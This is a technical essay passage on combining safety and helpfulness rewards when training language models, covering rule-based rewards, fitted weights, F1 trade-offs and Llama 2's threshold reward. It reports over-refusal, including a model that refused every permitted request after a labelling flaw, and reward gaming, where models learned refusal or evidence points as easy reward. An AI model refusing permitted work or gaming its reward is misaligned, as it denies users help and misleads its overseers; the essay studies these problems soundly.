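5. The interviewer works out what 30 to 1 means for an ambiguous question, such as how long a car tracker's battery lasts. Answering is worthwhile if fewer than about 3% of the people who ask are stalkers. The model should answer if the figure is one in 50 and refuse if it is one in 20. If the respondent finds either result absurd, they go back to step 3.

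6. If safety has sub-scores, the respondent now divides the 30 points among them. The interviewer later asks for weights on the full list as well, and raises any large difference with the respondent.

Before using the weights of 30 and 1, the developer has to put the reward models' outputs on these two scales. It is then worth training one model with a safety weight of 20 and another with 60, the two ends of the respondent's range. If the models behave almost identically, the choice of weight within that range matters little. Otherwise, the developer can show the respondent the requests that the models handle differently and ask which model got each one right.

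## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: fitting weights to ranked examples

The interview takes six steps to produce one ratio, and the respondent's first answer was badly wrong. Ranking responses is easier, because someone who can't say how many needless refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer can usually say which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Software can then look for weights that reproduce the ranking. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used a method of this kind since it launched GPT-4. Its later reward for GPT-5 takes a different form. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains how the earlier method works.

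### Statements, a grader and a sum

The method needs a written policy that says how the model should respond to each kind of request. Under the policy used in the experiments, the model should respond to a request for malware with a short apology and a refusal. If someone asks about methods of suicide, it should refuse more gently and acknowledge their distress. It should answer everything else, including requests that only mention a dangerous subject, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

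Mu and colleagues broke this policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, for example that it contains an apology, criticizes the user or includes disallowed content. A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The software combines these into probabilities for five classes, which run from "ideal" to "disallowed". Depending on the kind of request, this gives between 18 and 23 numbers, and the total reward is

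R = h + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where h is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is one of the grader's numbers, and each w is its weight. Since h has a weight of 1, every w is an exchange rate in points of helpfulness.

The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly on 518 responses that the researchers had labelled by hand, while the smallest judged 44% correctly. Models trained with smaller graders refused more permitted requests, so a poor grader can shift the balance between safety and helpfulness even if the policy stays the same.

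### Fitting the weights

To get examples, the researchers had a model write four responses to each prompt. For a forbidden request, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals (for example, preachy or nonsensical ones) and one response with the forbidden content. Their ranking follows from the policy, so nobody had to compare them by hand.

The software then chooses the weights that minimize a hinge loss:

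loss = average of max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The loss is an average over all pairs in which the policy ranks one response above the other. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better response scores at least one point higher. Otherwise it adds the shortfall. Suppose the helpfulness model gives working malware 3 points and a polite refusal 1. Without the safety terms, this pair adds 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 to the loss. To bring that to zero, the safety terms must add at least 3 more points to the refusal's score than to the malware's.

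Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Mu and colleagues used several thousand prompts but found that about 300 per category were enough for a low error rate, meaning that a flawed response rarely outranked the ideal one. That is plausible, since 300 prompts with four responses each give roughly 1,500 comparisons for about 20 weights. But the test examples came from the same process as the training examples, so the finding is weak evidence about other kinds of response.

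Fitting the weights also solves much of the scale problem. If a new helpfulness model's scores are twice as spread out, refitting will produce larger safety weights to match, so developers don't have to correct them by hand.

### Many weights fit the same ranking

The hinge loss uses only the order of the responses, so it requires the same one-point lead whether the policy ranks a polite refusal above a preachy one or a preachy refusal above a bomb recipe. The people who wrote 100, 80 and 50 for their attributes also gave their analysts only an order.

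In the malware example, let the weight w be the penalty when the grader assigns a 100% probability that a response contains disallowed content. Any w of 3 or more fits the pair perfectly. Suppose that during training the model writes a vaguer answer, about how such programs usually spread. The helpfulness model gives it 2.2 points, and the grader assigns a 20% probability of disallowed content. With a weight of 3, the total is 1.6, which beats the refusal's 1 point. With a weight of 30, it is −3.8. Both weights fit the pair equally well, but a weight of 3 teaches the model to give the vague answer, while a weight of 30 teaches it to refuse.

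The method settles the remaining choice of weights with weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero. Mu and colleagues used the strongest pull that didn't increase ranking errors on held-out examples. OpenAI says the aim is to enforce the safety preferences without affecting the final reward "more than needed", so that the helpfulness model can still influence things like writing style. The fitted weights are therefore close to the smallest that rank the examples correctly. That's sensible for apologies, but a developer worried about severe harm might want a margin above the minimum.

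The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave the ideal class 1, acceptable responses with flaws of style 1/3, wrong or illogical responses −1/3, and disallowed content −1. A second version multiplied all of these by ten. These are the results for a medium-sized model (the paper's table seems to have two column headings swapped, so the figures here follow its text):

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Permitted requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
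|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

With the smaller hand-set weights, an ideal refusal scored only two thirds of a point higher than a clumsy one, and the helpfulness model's score evidently outweighed that difference. Multiplying the weights by ten fixed most of this problem and made the model safer, but also led to more needless refusals.

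Mu and colleagues preferred the fitted weights, but their comparison doesn't show that fitting finds better weights. The large hand-set weights scored 4.1 points higher on safety but lost 6.0 points to over-refusal of permitted requests. A developer who values a point of safety at more than about 1.5 points of over-refusal would therefore prefer the hand-set weights. Fitting did give better style. Each result seems to come from a single training run, averaged over its last few checkpoints, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

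### The weight inside F1

The main experiment used a model about the size of GPT-4. One version had only helpfulness training, a second also learned from human ratings of responses to safety prompts, and a third used the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team rated the responses without knowing which version had written them. They judged that the model should have answered 283 of the prompts and refused 70.

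| Model | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Human data | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages:

F1 = 2SU / (S + U)

where S is the share of responses that aren't unsafe and U is the share of permitted requests that the model doesn't refuse. As Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F∗: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, explain, the measure comes from document search, where it combines the share of retrieved documents that are relevant with the share of relevant documents retrieved. They note that researchers have questioned even that use, and argue that a measure should match the objective.

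F1 implicitly weights safety against over-refusal, even though its formula contains no visible weight. A one-point change in S affects F1 about as much as a change of (U/S)² points in U, which is 1.10 points for the helpful-only model and 0.72 for the human-data model. F1 therefore gives safety and over-refusal roughly equal weight, but gives safety less weight in the model that refuses most.

This is why the helpful-only model has a higher F1 score than the human-data model. The human-data model is 6.36 points better on safety and 13.43 points worse on over-refusal, so anyone who values a point of safety at more than about 2.1 points of over-refusal would rank it higher. Compared with the rule-based model, the human-data model is 2.73 points better on safety and 12.31 points worse on over-refusal, so it ranks higher only if a point of safety is worth more than about 4.5 points of over-refusal.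 The helpful-only model beats the rule-based one only if a point of safety is worth less than 0.3 points. The rule-based model is therefore the best of the three over a wide range of values, from 0.3 to 4.5, but many developers would value a point of safety at more than 4.5.

Hand and colleagues mention that a weighted version of F1 has existed since the 1970s. The helpful-only and human-data models tie when the harmonic mean is weighted so that safety counts about 2.4 times as much as over-refusal. Publishing the weight would at least let readers disagree with it.

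The mix of test prompts acts as another weight. Mu and colleagues define "not unsafe" as a share of all responses, including those to harmless prompts. Four fifths of the test prompts were harmless, so the helpful-only model looks much safer than it is. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, only 69.34% of its responses were safe, compared with 99.82% for the human-data model and 96.03% for the rule-based one. On 198 permitted prompts from XSTest, a test for over-refusal, the helpful-only, human-data and rule-based models avoided refusing 99.5%, 95.5% and 99.5% of the time. Applying the same F1 formula to these figures gives 81.7, 97.6 and 97.7, so the human-data model now beats the helpful-only model by 16 points.

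Choosing between the last two requires an estimate of how many real requests are forbidden. On these tests, the human-data model prevents 3.79 more unsafe answers per 100 forbidden requests and adds 4 needless refusals per 100 permitted ones. The respondent in the interview, who minded one dangerous answer as much as 30 refusals, should choose the human-data model if more than about 3.4% of requests are forbidden, and the rule-based model otherwise. (XSTest prompts are meant to provoke needless refusals, so with ordinary requests the threshold would probably be lower.)

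### The mix of training prompts as a weight

Training maximizes the average reward over all the prompts, so each kind of prompt counts in proportion to its share. Suppose a model can't tell whether a borderline request is forbidden. Refusing gains g_r points if it is, and loses g_c points if it isn't. If such requests are equally typical of both groups, training favours refusal when

(number of forbidden prompts × g_r) > (number of permitted prompts × g_c)

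Doubling the number of forbidden prompts has the same effect as doubling the reward for refusing them, even though the reward's weights stay the same. Mu and colleagues used equal numbers of prompts that called for firm refusals and prompts that called for answers. When they varied the ratio, they saw a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

Developers choose very different ratios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes safety training with five harmful prompts for every harmless one. If gains and losses were equal, the formula would favour refusing a request that the model can't classify, unless the request was more than five times as typical of the harmless prompts as of the harmful ones. The model's other training tasks presumably reward answering, so the whole training run is less tilted towards refusal.

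A ratio that works for one model may be wrong for another. In an early version of the same project, Reflection enlarged the model used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and recipe fixed. Over-refusals fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while performance on harmful requests got slightly worse. A larger model can probably tell more borderline cases apart, so the ratio affects fewer of them.

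The mix can also change by accident. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that learned from written examples, without a reward. The developers raised the number of harmful starting prompts from 50 to 465 but kept the amount of general data the same, so its share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled. They then varied only the share of general data, from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell until the share reached 50% and rose again at 60%, while safety began to weaken at 40%. The rise at 60% may be chance, since each setting had only one training run. But the earlier accident is easy to repeat, because adding only safety examples raises the weight on safety.

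### One per cent of the labels

A predecessor of the human-data model in the OpenAI experiment got a perfect safety score but refused every permitted request in the test set.

Mu and colleagues traced the fault to the reward model's training data. They had asked annotators to collect varied responses to each prompt, but hadn't specified how often the responses to a permitted request should include a refusal as a bad example. Only a third of the permitted requests had one. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. The reward model learned to score a refusal of a permitted request almost as highly as a helpful answer, so the language model learned to refuse as an easy way to earn reward.

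The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, but that was enough to have this effect, presumably because the other 99% contained no unsafe requests and so taught the reward model little about when to refuse. To repair the safety data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each permitted request with a refusal from a list of about 50. The model in the tables above came from the repaired data, and it still over-refused more than the others.

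The weight that made refusal the best response to every prompt came from a detail the labelling instructions left unstated, so it took effect without a committee's approval, which no committee would have given. The rule-based reward avoids this particular failure by penalizing needless refusals directly.

### Whose ranking the weights reproduce

Fitting the weights to ranked examples means people don't have to answer the questions they answer badly, but the weights can't be better than the ranking. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on the policy, and don't say who those people are. If the policy ranks an evasive answer about drug doses above a frank one, the fitted weights will reward evasive answers.

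Ordinary preference data has the same problem, but it is harder to see. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model at OpenAI to write scoring guides that reproduce the choices of two reward models. The first reward model was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the second on those of people who knew OpenAI's policies better. The published categories for the first include none for safety. One guide for the second gave 30% of the weight to fulfilling the task and 5% to safety and ethics, with a separate profile for sensitive topics. Later guides matched the reward model better and mostly dropped explicit weights, which suggests that no single list of weights describes what the reward model had learned.

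Sodhi and colleagues weren't sure that editing such a guide would reliably change a model trained on it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested this six months later in *From Constitutions to Control*, using a method close to OpenAI's. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 scoring items and used 89 of them. Three open models each scored a set of responses on these items, then ranked the responses by how well they fitted the constitution.

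The researchers fitted the weights with a Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings. The probability that a response comes first is

P(y comes first) = e^r(y) / (sum of e^r over all the responses)

where r is the weighted sum of the scores. The same formula then applies to the remaining responses for second place, and so on.

The researchers then raised the weights on four helpfulness items by hand. All three models became more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request that they hadn't seen in training. A developer can therefore start from fitted weights and adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety without collecting new rankings. The researchers partly built in the conflict between the two by keeping only prompts for which the more helpful of two responses was also less safe. They also trained each model on the best response from a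 small ready-made pool, which gave it far fewer chances to exploit errors in the scores than full reinforcement learning would.

One fitted weight came out with the wrong sign. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, but the weights fitted to rankings from Google's Gemma model rewarded it. The fit reproduced Gemma's reading of the constitution, including its mistakes. With 89 overlapping items, a weight can also get the wrong sign because its item tends to occur together with something good. A person using OpenAI's method could have missed a similar error, but could have checked all 20 weights. Gaebler and colleagues suggest preventing such errors by requiring weights of zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones, so that the rankings determine only the sizes.

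*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also addresses the size of the weights. It trains a model to write weighted scoring guides for emotional support, and points out that a guide can rank the preferred answer first even when its priorities are wrong. It therefore adds a second reward for putting the weights in the right order. For safety, a developer could similarly state in advance that disallowed content must lower the reward more than any flaw of style.

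More elaborate weights may not be worth the extra effort. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared one hand-set list of weights with weights that a language model wrote for each task. The three models tested were 0.1 to 3.0 points safer with the hand-set list, and usefulness differed by at most a point. The researchers kept the hand-set list, partly because other teams could reproduce it.

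## What a weighted sum cannot express

The methods described so far all assume that some set of weights ranks responses correctly. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a case that casts doubt on this assumption. Two responses have the same total reward, though one is acceptable on both helpfulness and safety and the other is very helpful but dangerous.

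Raising the safety weight breaks the tie, but it also changes the ranking of answers that were already safe enough. In this invented example, the first two responses are a pair like theirs. The other two are a clear answer about a vaccine's side effects and a hedged one that mostly tells the reader to see a doctor.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Total, safety weight 0.5 | Total, safety weight 1 | Total, safety weight 2 | Total, transformed safety |
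|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | −2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Acceptable | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.69 |
| Clear | 3 | 2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 4.10 |
| Hedged | 2.2 | 3 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 3.59 |

Suppose the developer wants the acceptable answer to score higher than the dangerous one, and the clear answer to score higher than the hedged one. With a helpfulness weight of 1, the first preference requires a safety weight above 1 and the second requires one below 0.8, so no weight satisfies both.

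Decision analysts call a method compensatory if strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) suggests limiting this by setting an absolute minimum for each criterion and discarding the options that fall short. Maura-Rivero and colleagues keep all the options but change the rate of compensation. They replace the safety score s with

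T(s) = ln(s − τ + 1) if s > τ, and β(s − τ) if s ≤ τ

where τ is the lowest satisfactory score and β is a penalty factor. (This β has nothing to do with the drift penalty.) The last column of the table uses τ = 0 and β = 2. Below the threshold, losing a point of safety costs 2 points of helpfulness. At a safety score of 3, a small loss costs only a quarter as much helpfulness as safety.

The idea comes from the Inada conditions in economics, under which extra bread is worth a great deal to someone who is starving and almost nothing to someone with plenty of food. The transformation follows these conditions only partly, because the penalty for danger never exceeds β, while under the Inada conditions the value of extra bread grows without limit as the supply runs out. If the dangerous response had a helpfulness score of 6, its total would be 2 and it would beat the acceptable one.

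### How good is the evidence?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with the transformation applied only to the harmlessness reward, and compared it with a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, as judged by a language model, the new version won about 34% of comparisons, lost 11% and tied 55%, which means it won 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The baseline used only equal weights, so a plain sum with a better weight might have done as well.

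A more serious problem is that chance could explain the whole result. In an appendix, the researchers apply the transformation to helpfulness instead, and two of the settings amount to adding 3 or 5 points to every score. That doesn't change which response scores higher, so both runs should have roughly tied with the baseline. Adding 5 points gave a harmlessness win rate of 47%, but adding 3 gave 75%, with 52% on helpfulness, the same as the main result.

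Another run supports the same conclusion. When the researchers kept the logarithm but removed the extra penalty for low scores, the helpfulness win rate fell to 7% because the model kept dodging questions. The logarithm should have discouraged dodging, since it reduces the reward for being safer than necessary. These experiments give little reason to expect this particular formula to work better than the plain sum, though the argument against the plain sum doesn't depend on them.

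### Adding scores to require both

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation from a stated goal, that a response should be good on every property. They call a response good on a property if a person would prefer it to a reference response, such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the transformed score is

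u = log σ(r − r_ref), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Each transformed score is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on one property. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the two judgements are independent, the sum ranks responses by their probability of being good on both properties.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each property, and another has a 45% chance on harmlessness and a 99% chance on helpfulness. Measured from the references, the first response's raw scores are 2.2 on each property, and the second's are −0.2 on harmlessness and 4.6 on helpfulness. Both pairs add up to 4.4, so a plain sum ranks the responses equally. But the first is clearly better, because its probability of being good on both properties is 0.81, compared with 0.45 for the second. The independence assumption hardly matters in this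 example, because however the judgements are related, the first probability must lie between 0.80 and 0.90 and the second between 0.44 and 0.45.

The slope of log σ is the probability that the response fails on that property, so it acts as a weight that changes with the score. For the first response, both slopes are 0.10. For the second, they are 0.55 for harmlessness and 0.01 for helpfulness, so a small gain in harmlessness is worth 55 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. A transformed score also can't rise above zero, which limits how far extra helpfulness can make up for danger. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' formula has no such limit when it transforms only harmlessness.

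Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights, but the developer still has to choose the references. A higher reference for helpfulness lets gains in helpfulness keep their value up to a higher score. In the main training experiment, the team set it at the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses, because the best weighted sum of untransformed scores had used a weight of 0.6 for helpfulness.

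Their comparison is stronger than the Gemma comparison because they tried nine weights for the plain sum and reported the best. A response counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both properties, according to a larger reward model that was not used in training. The transformed sum did better, both after training and when the researchers skipped training and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 responses, so its advantage doesn't depend on how the training went. The test favours a method designed to require both properties, but a developer who wants both would choose the same test.

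A geometric mean works similarly, since it also adds logarithms. In *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, replacing the ordinary mean with a geometric one raised the success rate from 24.2% to 39.7%. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that is zero for severely unsafe content, however helpful it is.

But non-linear formulas can make training harder. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and found that they consistently worsened the results. Its main example combined the objectives' training losses, whereas Wang and colleagues transform the rewards and leave the algorithm unchanged, so their method may not have this problem.

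### When more detail makes an answer worse

These transformations work on each score separately and then add the results. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, describe someone who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. If every item had a fixed value, the first preference would make trousers worth more than jackets, so the person should prefer the six pairs. But both preferences fit a sum if the fourth pair is worth less than the third. Bouyssou and Pirlot also point out that taking logarithms turns a product into a sum.

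A sum of transformed scores is therefore quite flexible, but it still requires preferential independence, which means that the trade-off between any two criteria must not depend on the level of the others. Suppose a developer scores answers on detail, brevity and danger. The developer would accept 50 extra words for another working step in an answer about repairing a bicycle, but would want such a step left out of an answer about making a nerve agent even if it added no words. The trade-off between detail and brevity depends on the danger, so the condition fails.

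No transformation of the separate scores can repair this. Let v(d) be the value of detail and u(x) the value of danger level x. For the bicycle answer, more detail must raise the total:

v(high) + u(harmless) > v(low) + u(harmless)

For the nerve agent, it must lower the total:

v(high) + u(dangerous) < v(low) + u(dangerous)

The danger terms cancel, leaving v(high) > v(low) in the first case and v(high) < v(low) in the second. No choice of weights or curves can satisfy both inequalities.

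*Beyond Compromise* (2026) reports that a model's answers became steadily more detailed as the training weight on helpfulness rose. This is a problem if the safety score measures only how dangerous the topic is. The nerve agent answer then loses as many points with one step as with ten, so each added step raises the total reward. If the safety score instead covers the whole answer and falls with each usable step, a sum can work, because the score already includes the interaction between danger and detail. A developer can test the reward by adding correct steps to dangerous answers and seeing whether the total falls.

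The alternative is to let the balance depend on the request, as *Pragma-VL* (2026) does for models that handle images and text. Its reward model scores helpfulness and safety separately, and also gives a combined score that balances the two according to the request. This doesn't always help, since *RUBAS* found no benefit from writing new weights for each task.

Preferential independence also fails when one component has value only if another is present. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent trained on a sum of correctness, use of evidence, and penalties for cost, redundancy and unnecessary actions. This sum shaped better behaviour than correctness alone, but the agent could earn the points for evidence and efficiency whether or not its answer was correct. Liu and colleagues addressed the same problem by rewarding brevity only in correct answers.

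### Points that no weight selects

Suppose a model can answer a request in three ways, with these scores for helpfulness and safety:

- a full answer, (1, 0)
- a refusal, (0, 1)
- a partial answer, (0.45, 0.45)

The partial answer is on the Pareto front, because neither of the others beats it on both scores. But if helpfulness has a weight of w and safety 1 − w, the other two answers total w and 1 − w, while the partial answer totals 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the partial answer never has the highest total. It lies where the front dips below the straight line between the other two.

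Bao and colleagues object to weighted sums partly for this reason. The standard reply is that the developer doesn't need the partial answer. A model that gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the partial answer on both scores. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves in general that mixing two policies gives the weighted average of their results. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that if random choices are allowed, mixtures of the policies found with linear weights are enough.

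Language models already choose their words at random, so this reply applies to them. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that, under idealized conditions, when training includes a drift penalty, every best achievable trade-off between average safety and average helpfulness can be reached with some choice of weights. Under those conditions, a weighted sum loses nothing if only averages matter.

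A mixture of full answers and refusals cannot replace a partial answer if each response has to be acceptable. Someone who receives instructions for a weapon is just as dangerous if the next person to ask gets a refusal. Suppose the developer requires every response to score at least 0.4 on both safety and helpfulness. The partial answer meets this requirement, but every response in the mixture fails it, even though the mixture's average scores would pass.

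*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a medical treatment that may cure patients but has side effects. Each patient cares about their own result, not the average. The developer can either average the outcomes and then judge the average, or judge each outcome and then average the judgements. If an outcome is only as good as its lower score, the first method gives the mixture 0.5 and the second gives it 0. The partial answer gets 0.45 either way. With a weighted sum, the two methods always agree, so the difference is easy to miss. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) argue in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* that research on multiple objectives had largely overlooked the second method.

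Limits on average cost have the same weakness. Training on a weighted sum makes partial answers rarer. Suppose the starting model gives the three answers equally often and both weights are 0.5. By Lambert's formula for an ideal optimizer, partial answers would fall from 33% to 16% with a drift penalty of β = 0.05, and to 0.3% with β = 0.01.

If the developer decides that a safety score of 0 is much too high for the full answer and lowers it to −1, the partial answer gets the highest total for any helpfulness weight between 0.55 and 0.725. At 0.6, the totals are 0.2 for the full answer, 0.4 for the refusal and 0.45 for the partial answer. The transformations above also make bad scores count for more before the addition.

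Another option is strict priority, where helpfulness matters only between answers that are equally harmless. If this rule were applied literally to finely graded scores, helpfulness would almost never affect the choice, because exact ties are rare. *SPA* (2025), which gives harmlessness priority, also notes that developers can't feasibly perfect harmlessness before they start training for helpfulness, and it uses an approximation based on pairs of answers.

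### Even steps in the weight

Even where weights can reach every point on the front, it's hard to control the balance between safety and helpfulness by adjusting them. Jiang and colleagues show that models trained at evenly spaced helpfulness weights, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, usually bunch together on some parts of the front and leave large gaps on others.

Take only the full answer and the refusal, equally likely at the start, with β = 0.1. After ideal training, the model gives the full answer this often:

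| Helpfulness weight | Full answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 99.8% |

The step from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 38 percentage points, but the step from 0.7 to 0.8 adds less than 2. For a single prompt, Jiang and colleagues prove that the speed of movement along the front is roughly proportional to the variance of the difference between the two scores across the model's responses, divided by β. Changing the weight has the most effect while the model still produces different kinds of responses, and little effect once it nearly always gives the same one.

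The SURF method trains models at evenly spaced weights, measures the gaps between neighbouring results, picks new weights that should make those gaps equal, and then repeats the process. The test used a model with half a billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for factual accuracy. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap was 5.89 times the smallest. SURF cut this to 2.93, though the figure varied widely between batches of test prompts. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

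Whether models are evenly spaced depends on the units of the two scores, so a developer who doubles the safety scale will get a different set of evenly spaced models. For safety, spacing the models by their rates of violations and needless refusals may be more useful. Developers shouldn't present a weight halfway between two others as a compromise until someone has measured how the resulting model behaves.

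### Moving the front outwards

Some apparent trade-offs disappear with better training. Suppose changing one of a model's parameters by one unit raises helpfulness by 10 points and lowers safety by 1, while changing a second by one unit raises safety by 1 point and doesn't affect helpfulness. An update that weights safety and helpfulness equally moves the first parameter nine times as far as the second, so safety falls. Moving the second parameter twice as far as the first would improve both safety and helpfulness.

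*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* looks for such updates. Its method starts from the weighted update and corrects it towards the objective that would otherwise do worst. No objective's weight in the correction can exceed the weight chosen for it. The researchers report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarization and safety tasks with three families of models. They also prove that the method settles at points where the ordinary weighted loss has stopped improving. The gain therefore comes from pursuing the developer's weighted goal more effectively, without changing that goal.

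Extra computation after training can help too. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* trained a model to produce varied responses, then used software to pick the best of four. This improved the achievable trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. Without the selection step, the model did no better than one trained on the ordinary weighted sum.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the conflict between safety and helpfulness to the training prompts. On prompts written purely to test safety, more than 30% of a model's responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 responses instead of 16 didn't raise the ceiling. Many such prompts leave little room for an answer that is both safe and helpful.

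Their method, MORA, has a language model merge these prompts with requests of another kind, so that an answer can be both. It keeps prompts that draw a mix of safe and unsafe responses, then trains the model to prefer the most helpful safe response to the least helpful unsafe one. These are some of the results for a Llama 3 model trained on both goals at once:

| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
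|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| Ordinary preference training on mixed data | 56.15% | 71.05% |
| MODPO | 69.42% | 75.03% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.00% | 69.06% |
| MORA | 96.54% | 79.13% |

MORA scores higher on both harmlessness and helpfulness than MODPO and MO-ODPO, two earlier methods for training on several objectives. A developer choosing between the earlier two would have to judge whether about 26 percentage points of harmlessness matter more than 6 of helpfulness. MORA's higher scores on both measures show that this trade-off came partly from the training data.

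However, this is easier on the tests than in actual use. Huang and colleagues measured harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of mostly ordinary ones. A model that can tell the two sets apart can do well on both without trading helpfulness for harmlessness. Neither test measures how the model handles a question like the one about the car tracker's battery, which may come from a stalker or from the woman he is following, in the same words.

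## Llama 2 and GPT-5: a threshold and a product in place of weights

Meta and OpenAI have both published rewards for chat models that combine safety and helpfulness without weights. In 2023 Meta trained Llama 2-Chat on a reward that switches between a safety score and a helpfulness score, and in 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a reward that multiplies the two. Both formulas avoid some of the problems with weighted sums, but the developer still decides how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Meta did this by choosing a cut-off and tagging certain prompts as risky, and OpenAI did it by telling its graders how to score borderline answers.

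### Llama 2's switch

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, each with scores between 0 and 1. They tagged the prompts in their dataset that might draw an unsafe response. The reward was then

R = safety score, if the prompt has a tag or the safety score is below 0.15

R = helpfulness score, otherwise

Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. The reward stays at 0.9 for any safety score between 0.15 and 1.

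On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that the safety model scored below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe (its precision), and 55% of the unsafe responses scored below the cut-off (its recall). The other 45% of unsafe responses scored at or above it. When such a response answers an untagged prompt, the helpfulness model sets its reward.

The precision of 0.89 depends heavily on the prompts used to measure it. About 44% of the responses in Meta's safety data were labeled unsafe. If the test set was similar, then out of 1,000 responses the cut-off flagged 242 of the 440 unsafe ones and 30 of the 560 harmless ones, or about 5%. With the same error rates on everyday prompts, where perhaps one response in 100 is unsafe, it would flag 58 responses per 1,000. Only five or six of those would be unsafe, a precision of about 9%. Harmless answers to everyday prompts are probably easier to recognize,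 so the real precision on them was likely higher than 9%.

A higher cut-off would catch more unsafe responses but also penalize more harmless ones. On the test set, Meta's cut-off caught about eight unsafe responses for every harmless one. The ratio is usually worse among the additional responses that a higher cut-off would catch. A developer deciding whether to raise the cut-off needs to know that second ratio and decide whether it is acceptable, which is the same kind of judgement as choosing a weight.

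The tags matter even more, because helpfulness never counts toward the reward on a tagged prompt. If the question about finding a hidden car tracker is tagged, a good explanation and a flat refusal are scored only on safety, and the refusal carries no risk. Tagging more prompts therefore has much the same effect as raising a safety weight.

The safety score also reflects some helpfulness, because Touvron and colleagues mixed 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training. This made the model better at choosing between two safe responses. It scored the annotators' preferred response higher 94.3% of the time when they had rated that response significantly better, but only 55.3% of the time when they saw a negligible difference. For tagged prompts, the reward therefore ranks similar answers only slightly better than chance.

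### Normalizing the result

Touvron and colleagues then converted each reward R to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), and rescaled the results to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They did this for stability and to balance the rewards properly against the drift penalty.

Scores between 0 and 1 bunch up at the ends. The gap between 0.98 and 0.99 is 0.01, but in log-odds it is 0.70, about the same as the gap between 0.50 and 0.67. The rescaling keeps the size of the rewards steady relative to the drift penalty, which had a fixed coefficient of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

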